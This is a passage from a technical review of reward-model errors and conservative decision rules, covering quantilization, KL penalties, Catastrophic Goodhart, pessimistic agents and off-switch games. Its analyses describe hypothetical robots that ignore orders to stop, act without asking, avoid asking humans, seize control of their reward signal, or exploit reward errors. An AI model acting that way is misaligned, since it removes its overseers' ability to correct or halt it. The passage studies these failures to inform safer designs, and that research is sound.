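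Different pretraining also cannot correct a bias in the preferences themselves. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are overrepresented among the answers people prefer, so reward models learn to treat length as quality.

Combining different kinds of feedback could help with a bias like this. A dessert robot that asks its owner which flavour they like has a different weakness from one that watches the freezer, so disagreement between the two would be evidence of an error. But different kinds of feedback can also share an error. Someone impressed by confident writing will probably favour it both when comparing two answers and when rating one on its own.

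### Checks from outside

The most direct remedy is to compare the scores with something that does not share the members' errors. A program that checks mathematics answers can expose a mistake that every reward model in the ensemble makes. Few questions about what people want can be checked this way, so developers usually have to rely on a small number of careful human judgements or on another model.

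Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on examples of shared errors and of correct agreement. Given one of each from a familiar dataset, it ranked the shared error as more suspicious about 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, this fell to 64–66%, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained only to recognise true claims did better than the detector on familiar data, which suggests that labels showing which claims are true helped most.

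An imperfect check also adds noise that looks like shared error. Suppose a developer estimates each member's error by subtracting the check's score from the member's score. If the check rates an answer 1 point too low, every member appears to overrate that answer by an extra point. Afrin and Shihab proved that independent noise with variance τ² adds τ² to every variance and covariance among the estimated errors, while leaving disagreement between members unchanged. If five members have independent errors with variance 1 and the check's noise also has variance 1, the estimated errors have variance 2 and covariance 1. Their correlation therefore appears to be 0.5, and the five members seem equivalent to only 1.67 independent members.

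If a check makes the same mistake as the ensemble's members, subtracting one from the other cancels the shared error, so the members look more independent than they are.

Afrin and Shihab propose using two checks to deal with noise. The developer estimates the errors once with each check, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of estimates. If the checks' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the noise averages out and leaves the true covariance. This worked in simulation, but suitable pairs of checks may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as checks. The models agreed moderately on school mathematics (rank correlation 0.42) but tended to rank answers in opposite orders on open-ended prompts (−0.21).

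Even good checks may need a lot of data. On the mathematics task, Afrin and Shihab used exact answers as one check and a reward model as the other to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error. With 80 pairs of answers, the margin for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance they wanted to measure was 0.017. They estimate that a useful margin would require about 100,000 pairs. For questions that only people can judge, collecting that many reliable ratings would cost about as much as the human feedback that reward models are supposed to save.

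## Does staying close to known behaviour protect against a wrong reward?

An error that every reward model shares does little harm until an agent searches hard enough to find the answers that the error overrates. Developers who cannot remove the error can still limit the search by keeping the agent close to a baseline policy, a way of behaving that they already trust, such as imitating a person. Disasters that are rare under the baseline can then stay rare. How well this works depends on how developers measure closeness and how well they know the baseline, and it does not prevent mistakes that the baseline makes routinely.

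### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a simple limit called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and would give no weight to whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as the actions of a human trader, and ranks those actions by the learned reward. It keeps the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often the baseline takes it, and then picks one at random with the same weights.

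The safety proof is short. Let π₀(a) be the baseline's probability of taking action a. Discarding all but a fraction q of the probability, and rescaling what remains to sum to one, divides the remaining probabilities by q. The quantilizer's probability π_q(a) is therefore never more than π₀(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative:

Σ π_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, or 100 times when q = 0.01. If the baseline is a human trader with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the market, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds however wrong the learned reward is, and the designers don't have to define a crash.

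Without more information about the cost, no policy that guarantees this bound has a higher average learned reward than the quantilizer. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including a cost of 1 on any single action and 0 on the rest, so the policy canngive any action more than 1/q times its baseline probability. The quantilizer gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows.

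Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n answers drawn, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its baseline chance. Best-of-100 therefore has the same factor of 100, while best-of-12,500, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, has a factor of 12,500.

The bound is useful only for harm that the baseline rarely causes. Suppose the dessert robot takes its owner's choices as the baseline, with 70% vanilla and 30% chocolate. Its learned reward favours vanilla, so with q = 0.5 the top half of the choices is all vanilla. The owner prefers chocolate, and now gets the wrong dessert every evening rather than on 70% of evenings. This increase is well within the doubling that the bound permits.

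Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes each day with q = 0.01, and a disaster requires a particular unusual action on five days running, the disaster can be up to 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely as under the baseline. Choosing one plan for the whole week keeps the factor at 100, but the agent then needs a baseline for week-long plans. The bound also limits harm without taking benefit into account. A baseline that does good worth 10 and harm worth 9 on average is beneficial overall, but a quantilizer built on it could do harm worth 900 on average and still satisfy the bound.

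Cross and colleagues see their results on misjudged states as a reason to favour designs like the quantilizer over training alone. That seems right for tasks where ordinary behaviour is safe and a modest improvement is enough. But as q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer becomes an agent that maximises the learned reward.

### The KL penalty

Training for language models often uses a softer limit, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the original model π₀. The training maximises:

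E_π[r] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here r is the learned reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The same algebra as in Hahami and colleagues' worst-case formula gives the best policy, except that the weight shifts towards high scores instead of low ones:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the original model, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

An answer that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero, but the odds of any other answer can rise enormously because the exponential grows so fast. Suppose the original model writes a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 20 points above everything else. Its odds rise by a factor of about 7 with β = 10 and 485 million with β = 1. In the second case, the trained model writes it 99.8% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would write it at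 most once in 10,000 times, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

A cap on KL divergence is also weaker than the quantilizer's limit. The quantilizer's divergence from its baseline is log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) for q = 0.01. But another policy with the same divergence could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 38%. The cap limits only the average logarithm of the factor by which probabilities change, so a policy can make a few actions vastly more likely if it barely changes the rest.

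### Unlimited reward for a tiny departure

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this weakness has no limit when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any budget ε, however small, some policy has an average score above M and a divergence from the original model below ε.

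We can construct it by choosing a high threshold t and giving scores above t a total probability of 10/t. These scores then contribute at least 10 to the average. The divergence is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. The table compares a power-law tail, where the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with an exponential one, where it is exp(−t).

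| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence, power-law tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, the same gain in score requires almost no divergence from the original model. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. The learned reward can therefore rise without limit while the answers remain, on average, no better than the original model's.

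Kwa and colleagues also studied a system, equivalent to a quantilizer, that draws answers from the original model and keeps only those scoring above a threshold. If the scoring errors are independent of true quality and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the original model's level. The factor of 1/q still limits the harm, but selecting answers no longer improves average quality.

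When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the result reverses. If true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. Suppose true quality is normally distributed and the reward model errs only on middling answers, by amounts that average zero. If these errors are spread widely enough, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a middling answer with a huge error than from an excellent answer, so selecting for high scores yields middling answers.

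The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring about tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. A direct search for high-scoring inputs found only modest scores. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain only 0.02 in average score. The search could not cover every possible text, so one with a far higher score may exist.

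Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out the theorem's extreme cases. This works if huge scores are always mistakes. But a cap would give a trading agent no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a bad one. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find the harmful policies, since many other policies score well too. Kwa and colleagues think the overoptimization seen in practice more likely comes from reward errors that depend on the quality of the output. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why current training works as well as it does.

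### An imitation that cannot rule things out

Penalising an agent for diverging from a person's actual behaviour would at least exclude anything the person would never do. But developers have only a model that predicts the person, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this makes a large difference. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but an imitator trained on that person gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that takes the action with the same probability can have zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

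Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Any such model can be extended with the instruction "once event E happens, pursue the reward as well as possible". If this adds 30 bits to the program, the new model starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ of the old one's weight. Both models make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change that ratio. Once E happens, an agent can follow the new instruction from then on with a total divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats.

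The argument resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, in which a small addition to a program produced a rival explanation that no behaviour could refute. More training data from the person hardly helps, because it can only increase the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

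They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the baseline for the teacher. The agent could diverge from this baseline by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. An empty reply from the student earned a middling reward of 0.5, and with 20 nats the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the silence had begun, Mixtral also predicted that it would continue.

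An automated judge preferred the untrained baseline's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent. The average divergence per token was lower in these conversations, so a developer who looked only at that average might think the agent had become safer.

This is good evidence that a small budget can allow a lasting switch to simple, unwanted behaviour. It does not test the whole theorem, because silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian. But better imitators may not solve the problem, since a more careful reasoner would be more reluctant to rule things out.

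Changing the measure of distance may not help either. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. If total variation from the baseline is limited, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the learned reward, even if the baseline copies the person perfectly.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, so limiting how far an agent diverges from the imitator also limits how far it diverges from the person. The probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. Barla and colleagues' ensemble also takes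 a minimum, but it rescales the result to sum to one, which can raise a probability above the person's own. Nobody yet has a practical way to build the pessimistic imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### An agent that respects precedent

The proposal builds on earlier work about agents that treat novelty as a danger. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that learns how its world works and which actions bring reward. It can call on a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that the designers trust.

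The agent assigns a probability to each of its world models, which predict observations and rewards, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds *b*. It then chooses the plan with the highest minimum expected reward across these models. With *b* = 0.95, it ignores roughly the least likely 5% of its belief. This answers one objection to maximin over a feasible set, since a far-fetched possibility affects the plan only if *b* is high enough to include it.

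Before acting, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose:

1. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both models were true.
3. It hands over if that exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

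Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance of its calling the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might:

1 − (1 − b) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model. The constant c compares w with the prior probability of a second model, which matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models fit the evidence equally well, so their relative weights stay fixed. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the second model in its set of models. Under that model, an action that brings about E is worth nothing, so the agent picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst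 case of zero, calls the mentor.

The designers never have to describe E. The theorem does not assume that the reward reflects what people want, so it covers an agent whose reward is badly wrong. But the required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose w is 0.1 after a long period of watching the mentor, and c is 0.001. To keep the chance of causing E below 1%, the agent has to consider models covering 99.9999% of its belief.

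The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true world is among the agent's models, and the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor.
- The real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so that zero reward forever is worse than anything that actually happens.
- The agent's models include every world that a computer could simulate within certain limits of time and memory, and recognising E fits within similar limits.

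The first assumption is again realizability. Cohen and Hutter point out that it is harmless if the agent considers all computable worlds, but no computer could carry out the calculations. A practical agent would use a smaller set, which might not include the true world. Evidence could then reduce the weight of every approximately correct model, along with the versions that predict a bad outcome from E, and the proof would no longer apply.

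The agent also protects only against events that have never happened before. Bringing vanilla to a chocolate lover has plenty of precedents, so the theorem does not rule out the dessert robot doing it every evening. A harmless novelty, such as the first sorbet, counts as unprecedented just as a first kitchen fire does.

Even strong pessimism does not make the agent act like its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the coin is not fair. Reaching that certainty is an unprecedented event too. It can happen despite the theorem because the agent may bring the observer close to 99% and then leave the mentor to make the flip that reaches it. A slow harm built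 from familiar steps could occur in the same way.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose that in some of the agent's models, reward is whatever number appears at a keyboard, while in others it is the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent would judge that plan by the models in which the operators are unhappy about it.

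### Preserving the ability to do other things

Closeness can also be measured by an agent's effects instead of its actions. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues tested in the world with the crate, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes the hope that an agent which keeps many unrelated goals achievable will probably also keep the right one achievable.

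The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the agent could collect after taking action a in situation s. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the main reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale makes the penalty roughly independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards.

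Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. A shortcut that spills paint would change these values to 3, 6 and 2, a total change of 9, which is the penalty before scaling. If we divide this by 20, the total value after doing nothing, and multiply by λ = 2, the shortcut's reward falls by 0.9. If the shortcut earns only 0.5 more than a longer route that doesn't affect the auxiliary goals, the robot will take the longer route. The penalty counts increases as well as decreases, so it would also discourage the robot from gaining new power.

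Turner found that the method also led to cautious but effective behaviour in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. So designers can limit some side effects without listing them, and can use a related penalty to protect an off-switch. But the method leaves the main reward unchanged. Fetching the wrong dessert has almost no effect on what else the robot could do, so the penalty would not stop the robot from fetching it.

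*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies three weaknesses in the original: it requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. The new version can use other scores instead of those values. It adjusts λ during use with conformal methods, which tune a threshold from observed errors, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is an improvement for frequent, visible mistakes, but a low long-run rate is less reassuring if a single mistake could be irreversible.

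### How much caution is useful?

For best-of-n sampling, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise answers that look unlike the ones a language model usually writes. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. On unusual answers its predictions are worse, so the squared prediction error serves as a warning. The system picks the answer with the highest value of:

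score − λ × prediction error

Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this warning can work when several reward models would make the same error in scoring a strange answer, but it cannot help when the answer is ordinary.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter model and trained the predictor only on school mathematics problems. They then tested it on school mathematics, harder mathematics and a varied set of reasoning tasks.

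| Correct with 512 answers | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer answers before declining, so the penalty prevented most of the damage from choosing among more answers. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, and adding the reward model to the penalty made the results worse.

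Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer that ignored the requested format had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates, and caution moved it to 996th place. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Typicality is a good guide when a model's usual answers are sound, but it favours the wrong answer when the usual one is wrong, as the owner's habit did at the freezer.

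The theory covers only a simplified linear case, where the advantage over plain best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n). The comparison of prediction targets is more useful in practice. Predicting the reward model's features worked much better than predicting those of a random network. More accurate predictors often gave worse results, because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well and so failed to flag them.

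In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that caution at one stage of training can make a later stage more dangerous. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on preferences from AI feedback, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from the original model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the DPO penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

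Three settings are too few to establish a trend, since three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. The measure is also unstable. It divides the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. In the least conservative run, the difference swung to about −3 million. A likely cause is a starting accuracy of zero, which the formula replaces with roughly 0.00000012, so a later accuracy of 36% counts as a three-million-fold improvement. Such a negative difference would mean that true performance had improved faster than the learned reward.

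The proposed explanation is no better supported. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty makes the model's answers less varied and so easier to exploit, but their three models gave almost equally varied answers before the second stage, and the proof in their appendix implies that a stronger penalty increases variety. The same setting controlled both the first stage and the strength of a penalty in the second, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. They acknowledge that the work needs more settings, models and tasks.

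The warning could still be right in some cases. A strong penalty keeps a model near its original behaviour, which protects against a wrong reward only if the reward model is accurate there. A developer would have to check that accuracy on the original model's answers, using a measure that stays finite when the starting score is zero.

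## Do worst-case and ensemble agents still defer to humans?

Worst-case planning, reward-model ensembles and conservative baselines all aim to limit the harm from a wrong reward. Most work on these methods leaves open whether an agent using them would let people switch it off. The off-switch argument of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concerns an agent that averages over its beliefs, so it may not apply to one that plans for the worst case or takes the lowest of several scores.

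Simple calculations suggest that worst-case and ensemble agents can keep deferring to humans after a confident Bayesian agent has stopped. But they may also switch themselves off when they should ask a human, or ask and then ignore the answer. None of them defers if a harmful action scores well under every reward function it considers.

### Three decision rules at the off switch

The comparison of decision rules below, and the later version of Carey's game with three reward models, are new calculations and do not come from a published paper. As in the off-switch game, the robot can act, switch itself off or ask, and the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the action is worth. (This leaves out private information, which Garber and colleagues found can be a good reason to act without asking.)

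Suppose the action is worth either +2 or −50, and ε is 1%. If it is worth +2, the person wrongly refuses it 1% of the time, so asking is worth 1.98. If it is worth −50, the person wrongly allows it 1% of the time, so asking is worth −0.5.

| | Action worth +2 | Action worth −50 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ask | 1.98 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

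A Bayesian robot weighs these values by their probabilities, as in the formula of Wängberg and colleagues. Compared with acting, asking yields 0.02 less if the action is good and 49.5 more if it is bad. The robot therefore acts without asking once its odds that the action is worth +2 exceed 49.5/0.02, or 2,475 to 1. A robot with a wrong model of the human can easily reach such odds. If it starts with even odds and misreads two human choices as each 99 times more likely when the action is worth +2, its odds rise to 9,801 to 1.

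A maximin robot switches itself off, because asking could be worth −0.5 and switching off is worth at least 0. It never harms anyone in this game, but it does nothing useful. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a better fallback, because it calls its mentor when its own plan has a worst case of zero.

A minimax-regret robot asks, because its largest regret is then only 0.5. (If it can randomise, it asks 81% of the time and switches off otherwise.) With ε at 5%, its largest regret is 2.5 if it asks and 2 if it switches off, so it switches off too.

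Neither of these robots will act without permission as long as −50 remains in the set of possible values, however much evidence there is for +2. This is their main advantage over the Bayesian robot, which becomes less willing to ask as it grows more confident.

### Asking and then ignoring the answer

The advantage depends on the possible harm exceeding the possible benefit. Suppose instead that the action is worth −2 or +50. With ε at 1%, the minimax-regret robot still plans to ask, because its largest regret is 0.5 if it asks, 2 if it acts and 50 if it switches off. The person then tells it to stop.

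The order is 99 times as likely if the action is worth −2. But people sometimes make mistakes, so the order does not rule out +50, and a robot that only tracks which values are possible keeps both. If it solves the problem again, it could lose 2 by acting and miss out on 50 by switching off. It therefore acts, even though it asked and the person said no.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) illustrates the underlying problem using the example of a delivery robot that has fallen down some stairs. Either one or ten of its 1,000 cupcakes are broken. A passer-by reports that the first 100 are fine, which makes one broken cupcake more plausible. But if the robot updates each hypothesis separately, it still has one hypothesis with one broken cupcake and another with ten, and no record that the second has become less plausible. The same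 would be true if the passer-by had found the first 990 intact.

Their remedy is to give each hypothesis a weight and multiply it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. The agent then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and multiplies each regret by the weight of its hypothesis. In the off-switch example, after the order to stop, the −2 hypothesis has a weight of 1 and the +50 hypothesis has a weight of 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. The weighted regret is then about 0.5 for switching off and 2 for acting, so the robot obeys.

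Even the weighted robot still plans to obey and then changes its mind when the error rate is between about 3.85% and 4%. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) gives conditions that prevent such reversals. It also cites a result by Epstein and Le Breton that, under minimal assumptions, only an agent that maximises expected utility can avoid them altogether.

The larger drawback is that weights bring back the Bayesian's overconfidence. In the first game, with −50 and +2, misread evidence can shrink the weight of −50 until the robot no longer asks. The robot stops asking when +2 has 2,500 times the weight of −50, which is almost exactly the Bayesian's threshold. A robot that learns from orders will usually learn from other behaviour too, including behaviour it misreads. Designers could let only explicit orders change the weights, but they would have to decide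 in advance which evidence to trust.

More generally, a minimax-regret robot that cannot randomise asks when ε is below the smaller stake divided by the larger one. In both examples this limit is 2/50, or 4%. Above it, the robot makes whichever choice avoids the larger possible loss. With stakes of −50 and +2 it switches itself off, but with −2 and +50 it acts without asking.

Turner's proportional regret removes this dependence on the stakes by measuring the share of the available value that a choice loses. Under either hypothesis, asking loses a share equal to the error rate ε, while acting or switching off could lose all of it. The robot therefore asks whenever ε is below 50%, the worst-case share it would lose by flipping a coin to choose between acting and switching off. This makes it much more deferential, but it would ask about a possible disaster even when a 5% error rate made asking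 a poor idea.

Maximin can also lead a robot to ignore an order if stopping might be harmful. Suppose a robot is halfway through a task, and it considers two reward functions:

| | Carry on | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| First reward function | −50 | 0 |
| Second reward function | +2 | −60 |

With ε at 1%, asking is worth at least −0.5, so a maximin robot asks. If the person says stop and the robot solves the problem again without treating that instruction as evidence, stopping has a worst value of −60 and carrying on has a worst value of −50, so the robot carries on. The earlier maximin robot accepted shutdown only because every reward function in its set assigned shutdown a value of 0.

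### When every candidate approves of the action

None of these rules helps if the action is harmful but the robot considers only positive values for it. Suppose the action is really worth −50, but the robot considers only +1 and +2. With ε at 1%, asking is worth 0.99 or 1.98. Acting is better in both cases, so the Bayesian, maximin, minimax-regret and proportional-regret robots all act without asking. They would also ignore an order to stop, because they would treat it as a mistake.

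If the robot believed the person never errs, asking would be worth exactly as much as acting. If asking then caused even a tiny delay, the robot would act instead.

Adding −50 to the set would make the minimax-regret robot ask again, and the designers would not need to say how likely −50 is. A Bayesian robot would ask only if it gave −50 enough probability. This is a good reason to prefer a worst-case rule when designers can name a danger but cannot estimate its chance. But if they added a disaster to every action, a minimax-regret robot would ask before doing anything, and a maximin robot would always switch off.

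### Three reward models in Carey's game

An ensemble is more likely to include a reward function that scores the robot's action badly. Carey's sign-error game is a simple test. A robot whose formula is 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ ignores orders to stop. If this error has a 10% chance and θ has an even chance of being 1, the person loses 0.10 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 on average.

The robot now has three reward models, each with a 10% chance of the sign error, and uses the lowest of their scores for each value of θ. When θ is 0, all three models give the action a score of 2, so a fault does no harm. The table compares the minimum with the mean of the three scores when θ is 1.

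| Faulty models | Chance if faults are independent | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | −50 | −50 |
| One | 24.3% | −50 | −15.3 |
| Two | 2.7% | −50 | 19.3 |
| Three | 0.1% | 54 | 54 |

If the robot takes the minimum across the three models, one correct model is enough to make it obey an order to stop, because it can explain the order by concluding that θ is 1. The minimum fails only when all three models are faulty, which reduces the expected loss from 2.5 to 0.001 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.025. The mean also fails when two models are faulty, so its expected loss is 0.70.

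If all three models share the fault, for example because the team copied one programmer's formula into each, the loss is still 2.5. Suppose instead that each model is still faulty 10% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that one common mistake affects all three, and their other faults are independent. The expected loss is then about 0.27, more than ten times the figure for fully independent faults. Adding more models could never bring it below 0.25.

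Taking the minimum would make the robot less useful when a fault makes a good action look terrible, because one faulty model out of three is enough to stop the robot from taking that action. With independent faults, this happens 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single model. The robot would still not resist being switched off.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give a reason to keep the members' scores separate. They model a person with limited rationality and prove that a robot will remain under that person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. The spread of an ensemble's scores might represent this uncertainty, which a single predicted score does not. But uncertainty alone is not enough, since the robot that considered values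 of +1 and +2 was uncertain and still had no reason to ask.

### An agent that would rather not ask

The robots discussed so far chose not to ask because obeying a wrong answer would lead to a bad outcome. An agent may also avoid asking because it expects the answer itself to leave it worse off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their argument to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers what an agent expects to achieve. As Bradley and Steele (2016) explain in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, an agent without the information has to choose the action with the best average result, while an agent with it can choose the best action for each possible answer, so its average result is never lower.

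The theorem assumes the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts AI systems will meet either condition. Designers might want agents to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and such agents sometimes avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard, so a real agent would have to approximate it and might know this. Neth cites a result that if an agent gives any probability to updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it does best by refusing free information.

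That result does not show that the situation will involve an off switch or be common. Neth replies that a single refusal could be catastrophic, and that people who promise provably beneficial AI should be the ones to show that refusals are unlikely. This is a fair objection to a guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how often a well-designed agent would refuse.

Agents that use sets of probabilities give a more concrete reason for concern. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. You can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't.

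Before a maximin agent knows which urn was chosen, the chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. Once the agent learns which urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold no black marbles or ten. The bet's average value is then between −1 and 3, so the agent declines it. If the agent foresees this, it will pay any price below 1 to avoid finding out which urn it is.

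Researchers call this effect dilation, meaning that a precise probability becomes a wide range whatever the agent observes. It also applies to the off switch. Suppose a robot knows that an action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, but has no idea how a person's answers relate to its value. Acting at once has an expected value of 1. After either "yes" or "no", the chance that the action is good could be anything from 0 to 1, so a maximin robot would switch off and get 0. Agreeing in advance to follow the answer is even worse, with an expected value of −0.5 if the person is always wrong. The robot therefore acts without asking, although it knows there is a 50% chance that the action is harmful.

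Grünwald and Halpern (2014) prove a general version of this in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. If an agent knows the probabilities of whatever determines its payoff, but knows nothing about how a signal relates to it, the plan with the best worst case is to ignore the signal. In their example, a doctor deciding between flu and tuberculosis learns the patient's address, but has no idea how the two diseases vary between neighbourhoods. Ignoring the address seems sensible, but ignoring a person who tells a machine to stop is much less appealing.

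The robot can avoid this problem without a complete model of the human. In the example with 3 and −1, knowing that the person is wrong less than 25% of the time is enough for the robot to ask. But the designers have to supply that limit, because the robot cannot derive it from behaviour alone.

### Would keeping to a plan help?

In the urn example, the agent avoids information partly because it knows it will abandon a good plan after learning more. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) relates such reversals to two imaginary opponents, one who chooses the probabilities before the agent sees the signal and one who chooses them afterwards. The opponent who chooses beforehand seems the better model for an off switch, because pressing the switch does not change what the person wanted or how reliable they are. An agent facing that opponent does best to plan for every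 possible signal in advance and keep to the plan, as the infra-Bayesian update does.

Keeping to a plan prevents free information from harming the agent, but only if the agent may ignore what it learns. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that a maximin agent never loses by receiving a signal if it can choose the same action whatever the signal is. If the agent has to act on the signal, the information can have negative value.

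In Iskandar's example, doing nothing is worth 0, and acting is worth 1 if a signal matches a hidden fact and −1 if it doesn't. The signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent does not know whether the signal and the fact always match or always differ. Suppose the agent has to act on one signal and do nothing on the other. If the signal and the fact always differ, it acts half the time and loses 1 each time, so its guaranteed value is −0.5. An agent that could ignore the signal would do nothing and get 0.

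Iskandar points out that people who commission medical research do not have this problem because they are free to ignore an inconclusive result. But an off switch is meant to deny the robot that freedom. A maximin robot that must obey the answer may prefer not to ask. Letting it ignore the answer removes its reason to avoid asking, but then asking no longer guarantees that it will stop.

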